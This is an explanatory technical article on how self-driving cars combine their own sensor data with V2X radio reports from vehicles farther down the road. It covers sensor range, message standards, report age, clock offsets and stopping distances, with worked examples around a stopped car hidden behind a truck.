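# Combining a self-driving car's own sensors with reports from vehicles farther down the road: sensor range, mismatched timestamps and safety

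## What do a car's own sensors and other vehicles' reports each tell it?

A self-driving car plans its movements from a picture of the surrounding road, which its computers rebuild several times a second using the car's own sensors. Those sensors have a limited range, and a truck or a building blocks most of them completely. Engineers try to extend the picture by having vehicles farther along the road broadcast radio messages about what they detect. Vehicles behind them combine these messages with their own sensor measurements. Researchers call this cooperative (or collaborative) perception. They call the car whose decisions are being discussed the ego vehicle, and anything farther along the road in its direction of travel is downstream of it.

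In *Facilitating connected autonomous vehicle operations using space-weighted information fusion*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) pointed out that researchers had studied control from locally sensed data at length, but had offered little guidance on fusing those data with information from farther down the road and "from different time stamps". To address this, they developed a lane-changing system that learned by trial and error in simulated traffic.

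### Cameras, lidar and radar

A camera records colour and texture, so software can read a traffic light or a stop sign from its images, but the software has to infer distance. The survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists poor light, bad weather and accuracy at long range among the camera's weaknesses.

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. A pulse that comes back after 1.33 microseconds has hit something 200 m away. Many thousands of these measurements make up a point cloud, a set of dots in three dimensions that traces the surfaces around the car. The geometry is precise, but *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) lists cost, the volume of data, and trouble in heavy rain or fog as drawbacks.

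Radar uses radio echoes to measure both distance and speed. It measures speed directly, because an echo from something the car is approaching returns at a slightly higher frequency (the Doppler shift). For a radar at 77 GHz, a common band for cars, a closing speed of 30 m/s produces a shift of about 15 kHz. Rain, fog and snow hardly affect radar, but its resolution is coarser than that of a camera or lidar, so an echo is often not enough to identify the kind of object that produced it.

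Each type of sensor has weaknesses that another can make up for, so many developers equip their cars with several types. The sixth-generation system that Waymo (2026) announced for its driverless ride service has all three.

The car also needs its position on a map. Satellite positioning gives it a fix, and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation tracks its movement between fixes. Zhang and colleagues put the best satellite method, which uses correction signals, at centimetre accuracy, but tunnels block the signals and tall buildings reflect them. Software can also locate the car by matching the shapes in the lidar point cloud to a map, either stored beforehand or built during the drive. According to Zhang and colleagues, cooperative systems typically combine lidar positioning that builds its map during the drive with the satellite and inertial data to estimate the car's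 position and heading, together called its pose. An error in the pose does little harm when the car brakes for something its own lidar has measured, since the lidar gives the distance from the car itself. The error matters much more when measurements from two vehicles have to go onto one map.

Sensor range is the distance within which a car's own sensors reliably detect an object. It depends on the kind of object and assumes a clear line of sight, which traffic often blocks. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) identifies occlusion and long range as the persistent problems for a vehicle that relies on its own cameras and lidar.

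### Reports by radio

V2X (vehicle-to-everything) covers radio links between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment, pedestrians, cyclists or a network. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communications* (2024), V2X devices continuously exchange speed, position and other data. A report is any message about the road that the ego vehicle receives over V2X. It may contain only the sender's position and speed, in a format set by industry standards, or it may contain a hazard warning or data from the sender's sensors.

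The message can travel by two routes. *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator, distinguishes direct links, which use their own band and need no mobile network, from links through a mobile operator. Direct links suit urgent messages. *Interoperable Connectivity* (Chang, Hatcher and colleagues, 2024), a technical supplement to the US government's V2X deployment plan, assigns the network route to uses that tolerate more delay. Its example of what direct links add "beyond sensor range" is a warning that a vehicle many places ahead in traffic has braked suddenly.

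A roadside unit is a fixed post with a radio that exchanges messages with passing vehicles. The FCC's legal definition covers only the radio, and it includes portable radios if they stay still while operating. Researchers usually mean a post that also has cameras or lidar, which can report on vehicles that have no radio.

Connectivity range is the distance within which the self-driving car receives and uses reports from other vehicles. It is normally longer than sensor range. A truck that blocks a laser beam may only weaken a radio signal, and a roadside unit or a network can relay the message around the truck.

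### A stopped car behind a truck

Suppose an ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and its sensors reliably detect cars up to 200 m away. A car has stopped 400 m ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, hidden by a truck between them. Another vehicle near the stopped car has detected it and reports it by radio.

At that speed the ego vehicle would reach the stopped car in a little over 13 seconds. The stopped car would be out of range of the ego vehicle's own sensors for half of that time, leaving 6.7 seconds at best. The truck could block the view for most of those 6.7 seconds. As long as it stays in the lane, the lidar measures only its rear doors. If its driver swerves out late, the first measurement of the stopped car might come at 80 m, with less than three seconds left.

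Dong and colleagues drew a similar scene, which shows that good local data can favour the wrong choice. The vehicle just ahead of the ego vehicle is moving faster than the one in the next lane, so a planner (the software that chooses the car's movements) with only local information would stay in its lane until it had to brake sharply or swerve. With a report from downstream, it can slow down early, change lanes while there is still room, or do both.

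### Raw data, feature maps and object lists

The sender in this example could transmit its measurements at three stages of processing.

Another vehicle could send its raw data, such as a point cloud or camera images. The ego vehicle then converts this data to its own coordinates, adds it to its own data and runs one detector on the combined set. This is called early fusion. Keeping all the data helps most with small, distant or half-hidden objects, because a few laser points from each vehicle may together be enough to detect an object that neither could detect alone. But according to *SimBEV2X* (2026), which presents a large simulated dataset for this kind of work, sending raw data takes more bandwidth than current V2X systems have. Early fusion also requires accurate alignment. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, a survey of some 400 publications,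 that even modest errors in timestamps or calibration distort the merged geometry. If two scans of a car moving at 30 m/s are a tenth of a second apart and the difference isn't corrected, the merged cloud shows the car twice, 3 m apart.

Alternatively, the sender could run its data through the first part of a neural network and transmit the output, called a feature map. This is usually a grid of the road seen from above, in which each cell holds a set of numbers that the network has learned to compute about that patch. The ego vehicle shifts and rotates the grid to fit its own, merges the two, and runs the rest of the network to detect objects. Researchers call this intermediate fusion, and both surveys describe it as the mainstream approach in current research. It needs far less bandwidth than sending raw data, but the sender and receiver must use the same network for the first part, because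 a different network can't interpret the numbers correctly. *SimBEV2X* reports a large drop in performance when the networks differ, and expresses doubt that the method is practical for a mixed fleet. This is a serious restriction on public roads, where the sender may come from any manufacturer.

In late fusion, the sender detects objects itself and transmits a list of them, giving each object's position, size, speed and a label such as "car". The ego vehicle works out which entries refer to objects it has already detected and combines the estimates. The lists are small, and the ego vehicle can use them regardless of which sensors or software produced them. But merging lists cannot recover an object that no sender detected. Hu and colleagues conclude that late fusion is attractive for deployment but improves perception less than the other methods do.

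The sources disagree somewhat about which method detects objects best. *SimBEV2X* ranks intermediate fusion above early and late fusion, while Hu and colleagues treat early fusion as close to an upper bound. Both can be right, because the upper bound assumes ideal synchronisation, accurate calibration and plenty of bandwidth, and real vehicles fall short of these conditions. The categories are also a little loose. Zhang and colleagues classify DiscoNet as late fusion, while Hu and colleagues list it among the systems that exchange features.

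The ranking matters less for the stopped car. Much of the benefit of raw data and feature maps comes from combining partial views of the same object, and here the ego vehicle has no view to contribute. One line in an object list (a car, at this position, with speed zero) holds nearly everything the planner needs, though it leaves out the evidence behind the report.

### What makes the report hard to use

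**The ego vehicle cannot check the report.** The stopped car is out of range and behind a truck, so the ego vehicle's sensors would return the same data whether or not it was there. Their failure to detect it is therefore no evidence against the report, and will remain weak evidence later if the truck is still in the way. If the report is an object list, the ego vehicle also cannot re-examine the measurements behind it. *SafeCoop* (2025), a study of safety in collaborative driving, observes that the sender's errors then propagate "with limited opportunity for correction". For at least 6.7 seconds, the planner has to decide how far to rely on an unknown vehicle's detector. Ignoring a real stopped car could cause a collision, but braking hard for one that does not exist is also dangerous on a fast road with traffic close behind.

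**The report describes an earlier moment.** A report's age is the time between the moment it describes and the moment the ego vehicle's planner uses it. This includes the time taken for the sender's software to detect the other car, for the radio to transmit the message and for the ego vehicle to process it. If the report is half a second old, the ego vehicle has driven 15 m in the meantime, but it can easily allow for that because it measures its own motion. Allowing for the other car's motion is harder. If that car had already stopped when the sender detected it, its reported position is still good unless it has pulled away since. If it was still moving at 20 m/s, it could now be up to 10 m farther on, depending on how hard its driver was braking.

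To make such a correction, the ego vehicle first calculates the report's age by comparing the sender's timestamp with its own clock. The two clocks may disagree, which engineers call a clock offset. If the sender's clock is a tenth of a second slow, the report looks a tenth of a second older than it is, and a correction for a car moving at 20 m/s puts that car 2 m too far down the road. An offset is more dangerous than delay alone, because the ego vehicle can calculate how late a message is when the clocks agree.

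**The sender measured from another position.** Its lidar gives the stopped car's position relative to the sender, say 50 m ahead and slightly to the right. Converting that to a map position means rotating the measurement by the sender's heading and adding the sender's position, so an error in either one shifts the result. A one-degree error in heading moves the stopped car 0.9 m sideways at 50 m. If the sender's position is also wrong by 2 m in the same direction, the total error is almost 3 m, which puts the stopped car in the neighbouring lane on a road with 3.5 m lanes. The receiving car's planner would then stay in the blocked lane or leave a clear one.

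The ego vehicle's own pose adds a second error of the same kind, which grows with distance. If its heading is one degree off, a point 400 m away shifts by 7 m, or two lanes. Comparing the reported car and the lanes on one map avoids this problem, because an error in the ego vehicle's heading then moves both alike. No similar method removes the sender's error. The sender's viewpoint can also matter. A sender that has already passed the stopped car measures its front, but the ego vehicle needs to stop short of the car's rear bumper, and the length in between is partly the detector's estimate.

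In practice these errors occur together. Suppose the ego vehicle has come within 200 m, the truck has moved over, and the lidar now detects a stationary car 6 m from the reported position. The car may have rolled forward after the sender measured it, a clock or a pose may have been wrong, or there may be two cars, one hidden behind the other. The ego vehicle can't tell which from the 6 m gap alone, and it would need a different manoeuvre if there were two cars.

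## How far can onboard sensors see, and how far ahead must a driving decision look?

The ego vehicle in the example could detect a car up to 200 m away, which is a fair figure for an ordinary lidar in clear air. *FirstLight Lidar on a chip*, from the driverless truck operator Aurora, shows a conventional lidar reaching 200 m. The figure doesn't apply to other objects or other weather, though. A lidar that detects a white van at 200 m may miss a child in dark clothes at 60 m, and in fog it may miss both.

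### Why detection gets harder with distance

A lidar sends out its pulses in slightly different directions, so the gaps between them widen with distance. If neighbouring beams are 0.1 degrees apart, the points land 0.17 m apart on a surface 100 m away and 0.35 m apart at 200 m. The back of a car, about 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, would return roughly 90 points at 100 m, 20 at 200 m and 5 at 400 m. Five points are evidence that something is there, but they are too few to show much about what it is.

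A camera divides the view more finely than lidar does. The test vehicle in *A Multi-Modal Benchmark for Long-Range Depth Evaluation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Walz, Ramazzina and colleagues, 2025) had lidar beams at least 0.11 degrees apart and a camera with pixels 0.02 degrees apart. In that camera's image, a car is about 26 pixels wide at 200 m and 13 at 400 m. That may be enough to recognise the car, but not to locate it accurately. In clear daylight, on scenes up to 200 m deep, distance estimates from a single camera were wrong by 13 m on average. Adding the lidar points cut the error to less than 3 m.

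Debris on the road is even harder to detect. An object 15 cm high at 150 m spans only 0.057 degrees, so it can sit entirely between two lidar beams. Ritter (2025) calculated in *Challenges of Automotive Perception Under Adverse Visibility Conditions for Automatic Driving Systems* that a lidar would need beams about 0.01 degrees apart to detect it reliably, or about 2,000 rows of points in a field of view 20 degrees high. The lidar that Walz and colleagues used had 128 rows.

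Range also depends on the strength of the returning light. For a surface wider than the beam, this strength is proportional to the share of light the surface reflects and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. A surface that reflects a ninth as much light can therefore be detected only a third as far away. The specifications for one surveying lidar follow this rule closely, giving a range of 250 m for surfaces that reflect 90% of the light and 120 m for those that reflect 20%.

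Makers usually advertise a sensor's maximum range, the greatest distance at which it can register a return. A planner can count only on the sensor range, the shorter distance within which the software detects objects reliably. Reliable detection means finding enough points to separate an object from the road, and continuing to find them from one scan to the next, without reporting many objects that don't exist.

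### Rain, fog and spray

Water droplets weaken lidar returns by scattering light out of the beam, and they produce false returns close to the car by scattering some light straight back. Walz and colleagues define visibility as the distance over which fog removes 95% of the light. A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so if visibility is 200 m, a car 200 m away returns 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the light it would return in clear air. This assumes that fog dims the infrared laser as much as it dims visible light.

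Most lidars then discard all but the two or three strongest peaks in the signal from each beam, and in fog all of these may come from droplets. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) recorded the full signal in a car park, with a fog machine running between the sensor and cars 10 to 20 m away. In the hardest recordings, where less than 40% of the usual light came back from the cars, the cars' reflections were among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9% of the beams that hit them. A fog machine makes small, dense patches, unlike most fog on roads, but the cars were also very close.

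Walz and colleagues tested sensors at longer distances in a 200 m weather chamber in Japan. In daylight, the average distance error of lidar and camera together rose from 2.75 m in clear air to 11 m in heavy rain (30 to 80 mm an hour) and 36 m in fog. DVN, a trade publication, puts average rainfall in Europe at around 5 mm an hour and a thunderstorm at around 50, so ordinary rain should increase the error much less.

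Gated cameras performed far better. A gated camera sends out a flash of laser light and opens its shutter only when light reflected from a chosen distance is due back, which excludes most of the glare from nearby droplets. A pair of these cameras had an average error of 5.4 m in fog. Ritter, who worked on that benchmark and on a project that developed a gated camera, also reported fog tests in which gated and thermal cameras detected pedestrians about 30 m away that a lidar and an ordinary camera both missed.

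Tyre spray also adds many false returns to the lidar signal, and the spray is thickest right behind a truck, where the view is already poor. Waymo says its current lidar works better in heavy spray on freeways, but doesn't say at what distance.

### Makers' figures and independent tests

Companies that run driverless vehicles publish sensor ranges much longer than 200 m. Waymo (2024) claimed that the 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars of its sixth-generation system give overlapping views up to 500 m away. Waymo (2020) claimed that the previous generation's cameras could identify pedestrians and stop signs beyond 500 m, so the newer figure may be more accurate for the cameras than for the lidar.

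For trucks, Aurora's *The road never sleeps* (2025) put the range of the company's lidar at over 450 m, "nearly twice as far as conventional lidar". *Autonomous Trucking* (Ezzy, 2026), a set of Aurora slides for California's transportation commission, gave 1,000 m for the next version and "more than 34 seconds of planning horizon", which is the time a truck takes to cover that distance at 65 mph (29 m/s). When the new hardware came out, Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* repeated the 1,000 m figure, while InsideEVs gave half a mile, about 800 m, in direct sunlight or at night.

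These distances are all manufacturers' claims. Neither Waymo's 2024 announcement nor Ezzy's slides give the size or reflectivity of the object, or how often the sensor detects it at the stated distance.

Independent tests show how much those details matter. In *Toward open benchmark tests for automotive lidars, year 1*, Jeffries, Bos and colleagues (2023) tested eight automotive lidars with advertised ranges of 100 to 200 m in a field in Florida. The target was a panel 15 cm wide and 80 cm high, about the size of a small child from the side, that reflected 10% of the light. The lidars' maximum detection distances averaged 50 m and ranged from 25 m to 120 m. Detection at long distances got worse when the testers put reflective cones and road signs beside the panels, as there would be at roadworks. The lidars date from 2022 and the target was deliberately difficult, so the test can't refute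 what Waymo or Aurora claim for their current sensors, but it is a good reason not to use an advertised maximum as a planning distance.

Regulators can require a more useful number, a detection range confirmed by testing. Regulation 157 from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts international vehicle rules, covers systems that drive a car on motorways while a driver stands ready to take over. The maker declares a forward detection range, and a testing body checks that the system detects a road user at that distance or farther. The minimum range is 110 m for a top speed of 110 km/h and 150 m for 130 km/h. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported the adoption of the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Drafts of those rules relied more on the maker's safety management and on monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according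 to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects vehicle regulations.

### What a longer range cannot fix

A truck in front of the ego vehicle blocks a strip of road that widens with distance. Suppose the lidar is in the middle of the ego vehicle's roof, and the truck is 2.6 m wide and 60 m ahead, which is a two-second gap at 30 m/s. On a straight road, the truck hides a strip 8.7 m wide, or two and a half lanes, at 200 m and 17 m wide at 400 m. A lidar with twice the range would reveal more distant road at the sides but nothing more in the ego vehicle's own lane.

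Mounting sensors high on a driverless truck helps them see over cars, but not over another truck's trailer. Bends and hill crests also block the view, so a range of 1,000 m is useful only where the road is visible that far ahead. In towns, the obstructions are closer. Landle, Isenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Edge-assisted Fusion and Path Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that buildings, trucks and parked vehicles can hide a moving road user until there is little distance left to brake.

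### How much road a stop takes

A vehicle keeps its speed *v* during the reaction time *t*, and then slows at a rate *a*. The distance it needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

If the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and takes half a second to react, it covers 15 m before it starts to brake. It then needs another 75 m to stop if it brakes hard at 6 m/s², or 225 m if it brakes gently at 2 m/s².

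| Vehicle and speed | Braking | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Car, 108 km/h (30 m/s) | hard, 6 m/s² | 90 m |
| Car, 108 km/h (30 m/s) | gentle, 2 m/s² | 240 m |
| Car, 40 km/h (11 m/s) | gentle, 2 m/s² | 36 m |
| Heavy truck, 108 km/h (30 m/s) | hard, 5 m/s² | 120 m |
| Heavy truck, 108 km/h (30 m/s) | gentle, 1.5 m/s² | 330 m |

With 200 m of clear view, the car can make an emergency stop with plenty of room to spare, but not the gentle one. Stopping within 200 m would take braking of just over 2.4 m/s², which passengers would notice but not find alarming. If a report prompted the car to start braking 400 m away, 1.2 m/s² would be enough.

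The heavy truck needs a longer distance to stop. The hard-braking figure in the table is based on a deceleration of 5 m/s², the minimum that UN rules set for heavy vehicles' main brakes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also includes one second before the brakes take hold, because air brakes need time to build up pressure. A gentle stop from 30 m/s takes 330 m, which helps explain why a truck company would pay for a lidar that reaches 450 m or more.

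Changing lanes can take more road than stopping. Suppose the ego vehicle signals for 3 seconds and then takes 5 seconds to cross. At 30 m/s that uses 240 m, even with a suitable gap already alongside. In dense traffic, the ego vehicle may have to wait for a gap. Suppose the cars in the next lane are travelling at 25 m/s, about 50 m apart, and the driver beside the nearest gap closes it. The ego vehicle gains 5 m on that lane every second, so it reaches the next gap 10 seconds later, after another 300 m. The whole manoeuvre would then take 540 m, but the stopped car is only 400 m away. The ego vehicle would have to slow down while looking for a gap, and an early report would let it do so gradually.

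### Clear views and blocked views

When the ego vehicle has a clear view of the stopped car from 200 m, it can avoid a crash without any report. The report gives the planner more time, so it can brake more gently or change lanes earlier. This also improves safety somewhat, because the driver behind has more time to react.

Behind the truck, the ego vehicle may need a report from farther ahead to avoid the crash. In the example, the truck swerved late and the lidar first measured the stopped car at 80 m. After half a second of reaction, 65 m remain. Braking at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle would hit the car at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h). On a dry road, many cars can brake at 8 m/s² or more, and at 8 m/s² the ego vehicle would stop in 71 m, including the distance covered during the reaction time. On a wet road that allowed only 5 m/s², the ego vehicle would hit the car at 16 m/s.

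Slowing slightly in response to an earlier report would prevent this. If the ego vehicle had slowed from 30 to 28 m/s before the truck moved over, braking at 6 m/s² would stop it just short of the car. On the wet road, it would have to slow to about 25 m/s beforehand. The planner could slow the vehicle by either amount well before it could confirm the report, with little harm done if the report proved false.

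### Could a car rely on its own sensors?

Much of this arithmetic also supports doing without reports, so that the car doesn't have to trust another vehicle's detector or depend on a radio link. A car driving at 27 m/s instead of 30 can make the gentle stop within 200 m, and one with a 450 m lidar can make it from 30 m/s. Behind a truck, the car can leave a three-second gap. At 30 m/s that is 90 m, enough for the ego vehicle to stop at 6 m/s² even if the truck hits the stopped car and halts on the spot. Regulation 157 already applies the general principle by requiring the system to lower its maximum speed when its actual detection range or braking ability falls short.

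Waymo's driverless service also supports this view. The company reports nearly 200 million driverless miles, some of them on freeways, and its description of the current system lists cameras, lidar, radar and microphones as the data sources. This suggests that a large service can run on onboard sensing, although a mileage total from the operator isn't a crash rate. Low speeds make this easier. According to Ritter, most robotaxis travel at 40 km/h or less, and a gentle stop from 40 km/h takes 36 m.

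But a car can match its speed to its sensor range only if it knows its current range, which changes with the weather. Ritter warns that simple rules of thumb don't estimate visibility well enough, and that by the time fog appears as false returns in the lidar data, it is already too late to switch the system off. Ritter proposes estimating visibility with a gated camera, an extra sensor that the car would have to carry. Driving well below the speed of traffic on a fast road also creates a hazard. A 90 m gap is hard to keep in dense traffic, because other drivers move into it and the car has to drop back again.

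A long following gap also does not protect against someone who comes from the side. If a pedestrian could step out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead, the car must be traveling at no more than about 8 m/s (30 km/h) to stop in time, even if it brakes hard. It would have to slow to that speed for every van that might hide someone, and stopping may not help against a vehicle that crosses its path at speed. In Landle and colleagues' simulated drives, shared sensor data helped with such hidden road users if the data reached the car's planner soon enough.

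## What does a report from down the road contain, and how old is it when used?

How soon a report reaches the self-driving car depends partly on the kind of message. Vehicles broadcast some standard messages up to ten times a second and others only after something happens on the road. SAE International, an engineering association, writes the US message formats, and ETSI, a telecommunications standards body, writes the European ones. China has its own.

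### A vehicle's own state

The simplest report describes only its sender. SAE International's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024) defines the US version, the Basic Safety Message. The message contains the vehicle's position, speed, heading, acceleration, braking status and size, and a vehicle normally broadcasts it every 100 ms. Its timestamp gives the time of the position fix in milliseconds since the start of the current minute.

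The European counterpart is the Cooperative Awareness Message, and its sending rate varies. Under ETSI's *Cooperative Awareness Service* (2025), a vehicle sends at least one message a second and at most ten. It sends one early if it has moved more than 4 m, turned more than 4 degrees or changed speed by more than 0.5 m/s since its last message. At a steady 30 m/s, a car covers 4 m in 133 ms, so it sends five to seven messages a second, depending on how often its software checks these conditions. A car braking at 6 m/s² changes speed by 0.5 m/s every 83 ms, so it sends ten messages a second.

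Soon after the car stops, the rate drops back to one message a second. If the stopped car in the example has a radio, the lower rate does no harm to vehicles that have already received its position, because that position isn't changing. But a vehicle that has just come into radio range may not receive a message from it for a full second, and at 30 m/s it travels 30 m in that time.

The timestamp again marks when the sender determined its position, not when it transmitted the message. Preparing the message can take up to 50 ms, so a receiver that counted from transmission would underestimate the position's age.

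### Lists of detected objects

If the stopped car has no radio, another vehicle or a roadside unit has to report it. In Europe the sender uses a Collective Perception Message, which contains the sender's position, a reference time and a list of objects. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) requires an ID number and a position for each object. The sender can add speed, acceleration, size and likely class, and it gives an error margin at 95% confidence for each position or motion value. It can also describe the areas its sensors cover, which helps a receiver tell empty road from road the sender could not observe.

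A vehicle checks whether to send such a message every 100 ms to 1 s, and some roadside units check every 50 ms. Under the default rules, the sender includes another vehicle when it first detects that vehicle, and again after the vehicle has moved 4 m, turned 4 degrees or changed speed by 0.5 m/s. Otherwise it repeats the entry once a second. Pedestrians and cyclists get more frequent updates because they can change direction quickly. If any one of them has had no entry for half a second, the sender should include them all.

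These rules save radio capacity, but they can leave an object out of a message while it is still on the road. The receiver therefore has to keep the earlier entry for a while. The message includes the total number of objects the sender is tracking, so the receiver can detect that the list is incomplete.

Each entry in the list has its own offset from the reference time because the entries come from several sensors. ETSI requires this offset to account for the sensor's processing time. If the sender combines measurements into a track and predicts it forward before transmitting, the offset refers to the predicted moment. For example, if the sender last measured a braking car 300 ms ago and has extrapolated its position to the present, the entry is marked as current although the measurement is 300 ms old. The sender can also attach a quality score, which falls when its sensors stop detecting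 the object, but the score doesn't show when the last measurement was made.

The US equivalent is the Sensor Data Sharing Message, which vehicles and roadside units can send under SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022). It also includes a time offset for each object. *Carma-platform v4.2.0*, open-source software for cooperative driving from the US highway agency (USDOT FHWA), reads that offset in milliseconds. China uses a Sensor Sharing Message. According to 5GAA (2025), an association of car makers and telecommunications companies, a Chinese roadside unit may announce that it has data and wait for vehicles to request it.

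### Hazard notices and work zones

European vehicles report events with a Decentralized Environmental Notification Message. A vehicle sends one when, for example, it breaks down or meets a hazard, and repeats it while the hazard lasts. The message contains the type of event, its position and how long the notice remains valid, which is ten minutes unless the sender chooses otherwise. Other vehicles can relay it across a chosen area, but they are not allowed to forward a Cooperative Awareness Message.

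A hazard notice has two timestamps, one for when the sender detected the event and one for when it issued or last updated the notice. Neither shows whether the hazard is still there. If a stopped car drives off after two minutes, the notice can remain valid for another eight minutes unless someone cancels it. In the US, a Basic Safety Message can include a hard-braking flag, which covers some of the same situations but disappears as soon as the braking ends.

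Information about roadworks often comes from further away. Many US road agencies publish work-zone feeds, which map companies and vehicle operators download as files over the internet. A typical entry contains the location, the closed lanes, and the planned start and end times. Its update time refers to the agency's record, so a feed refreshed a minute ago may still describe where the cones stood this morning. Under ETSI's rules, a roadworks vehicle can send more current information by including the closed lanes in its Cooperative Awareness Messages about twice a second.

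### How much data each report needs

If an object list doesn't fit into a single radio packet, the sender splits it into several messages that a receiver can use separately. A message is typically around 1 KB. Sensor data take up far more, but estimates of how much more vary widely. Landle and colleagues put raw lidar data at around 10 MB per update and their own compressed feature maps at about 17 KB. In *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception*, Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026) estimated 1.01 MB for similar feature maps, about 60 times as much.

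Their figure is easy to reconstruct. The feature map has 252 × 100 cells, each covering 0.8 m by 0.8 m of road, and each cell holds 64 numbers of 4 bytes:

252 × 100 × 64 × 4 bytes = 6.45 MB

The sender transmits only the cells that its neural network rates as likely to matter, about 16% of them, which brings the total to 1.01 MB. But it sends every number in those cells at full precision. Landle and colleagues compress their feature maps to suit a mobile network's uplink. One way to shrink 1.01 MB to 16 KB would be to store each number in 1 byte instead of 4 and keep 4 numbers per cell instead of 64, but that would discard a lot of detail. The two groups tested on different datasets, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures how much the extra compression reduces accuracy.

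| Data sent | Size per update | At ten updates a second |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar (Landle and colleagues) | about 10 MB | 800 Mbit/s |
| Full feature map (Yazgan and colleagues) | 6.45 MB | 516 Mbit/s |
| Selected cells only (Yazgan and colleagues) | 1.01 MB | 81 Mbit/s |
| Compressed feature map (Landle and colleagues) | 17 KB | 1.4 Mbit/s |
| Object list (typical) | 1 KB | 0.08 Mbit/s |

The raw figure may be too high. The simulated lidar in that study produces 1.3 million points a second, so at ten scans a second and 16 bytes a point, one scan would take about 2 MB. Even that is too much to broadcast. Jia, Mao and colleagues (2023) noted in *MASS* that regulators had allocated cellular V2X 20 MHz of radio spectrum in China and 30 MHz in the US, enough for a few tens of megabits a second shared among all the vehicles in range. They concluded that the network could hardly support every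 vehicle broadcasting raw data or feature maps, and proposed that each vehicle request sensor data from one neighbour at a time.

### From measurement to decision

Landle and colleagues estimated how much each step adds to a report's age, which is the time between the moment it describes and the moment the planner uses it. In their system, cars and a roadside unit send feature maps to a nearby server. The server merges the maps, detects and tracks objects, predicts their paths and sends one result back to all the cars.

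| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Car turns its lidar scan into a feature map | about 8 ms | processing time |
| Mobile network carries it to the server | 17 ms with 4 participants, 36 ms with 31 | simulated 5G network |
| Software packs and unpacks the data | about 3 ms each | timed on the server's processor |
| Server merges, detects, tracks and predicts | 71 to 123 ms | timed while replaying simulated lidar data |
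| Network sends the result to the cars | about 9 ms | calculated |
| Result waits for the planner's next cycle | 0 to 50 ms | planner runs every 50 ms |

In groups of 4 to 24 participants, 95% of results were no older than a limit that varied between 180 and 234 ms across groups, measured when a planner first used them. The two radio links accounted for only about 40 ms of that age in the larger groups, so a test that timed only the radio would miss most of it. A car travelling at 25 m/s moves 1 m in 40 ms and almost 6 m in 234 ms.

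These are bench timings combined with a simulated network, and a real vehicle would probably do somewhat worse. Landle and colleagues list sensor acquisition as part of a report's age, but their total doesn't include it. A lidar that rotates ten times a second takes 100 ms to complete a scan, so the first points are 100 ms old when the last ones arrive. The server also starts a merge only every 100 ms, so a feature map that just misses one has to wait for the next.

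An object list sent directly from one car to another avoids the server but has other delays. Once the sender has detected a car, the entry waits up to 100 ms for the next message, even at the fastest normal rate for a vehicle. The message then waits for a free moment on the radio channel. ETSI allows a packet a lifetime of up to one second, so a badly delayed one can still arrive. The receiver has to decode the message, check its digital signature and place the objects on its map before the planner can use them. 5GAA's account of the chain from roadside sensor to driver warning leaves the steps inside the receiving vehicle to each manufacturer, so the message standards alone can't guarantee a maximum age for the data when it is used.

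A report also keeps aging until a newer one replaces it. Suppose a car is moving at 25 m/s and each report about it takes 200 ms to reach the planner. The car covers 4 m in 160 ms, so a sender that checks every 100 ms whether the car has moved that far reports it every 200 ms. The planner's information is 200 ms old when a report arrives and almost 400 ms old just before the next one, when the car is almost 10 m from its reported position.

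### Old data and wrong clocks

Papers on shared sensing often use "latency" or "asynchrony" for several different faults. One is that the data are old. If the timestamp is right, the ego vehicle can largely correct for this. For example, if a report is 200 ms old and shows a car travelling at 25 m/s, the ego vehicle moves the car's reported position forward by 5 m. If the car has been braking at 6 m/s² since the report's timestamp, the corrected position is only 12 cm too far ahead.

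A wrong clock is harder to deal with. If the sender's clock is 50 ms slow, the same report appears to be 250 ms old, and the correction puts the car 1.25 m too far ahead:

25 m/s × 0.05 s = 1.25 m

Nothing in the reports reveals the clock error to the ego vehicle. An age of 250 ms is normal, and the digital signature is valid because it verifies the sender, not the clock. Every report from this sender has the same offset, so successive positions form a smooth track with the correct speed. The ego vehicle could discover the error if its own sensors also detected the car, but it would then need the report less. A fast clock is easier to detect if its offset exceeds the delay, because the reports then arrive with timestamps later than the ego vehicle's current time.

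5GAA calls for positions accurate to 1.8 m for its intersection warnings, which is enough to identify the correct lane. At 25 m/s, a 50 ms timing offset adds 1.25 m of position error, more than two thirds of that allowance, before any error from the sensors or the sender's pose.

Timing errors can misplace even the stopped car, because clocks inside the sender can also disagree. If the sender's lidar and positioning unit are 50 ms apart as it drives past at 25 m/s, it combines the lidar scan with a pose 1.25 m ahead of or behind the correct one. This shifts the stopped car's reported position by the same 1.25 m, and correcting for the report's age doesn't remove the error.

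### How vehicles set their clocks

Satellite positioning gives vehicles a common time. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out its distance from a satellite by how long the signal took to arrive, but its own clock is not accurate enough for this, so it treats the clock error as another unknown:

*ρ* = *d* + *cb*

Here *ρ* is the apparent distance to one satellite, *d* the true distance, *c* the speed of light and *b* the error of the receiver's clock. Signals from four satellites are enough to solve for three position coordinates and *b*. Light travels 3 m in 10 nanoseconds, so a receiver that measures its position to within a few metres also measures the time to within tens of nanoseconds, far more precisely than a driving system needs.

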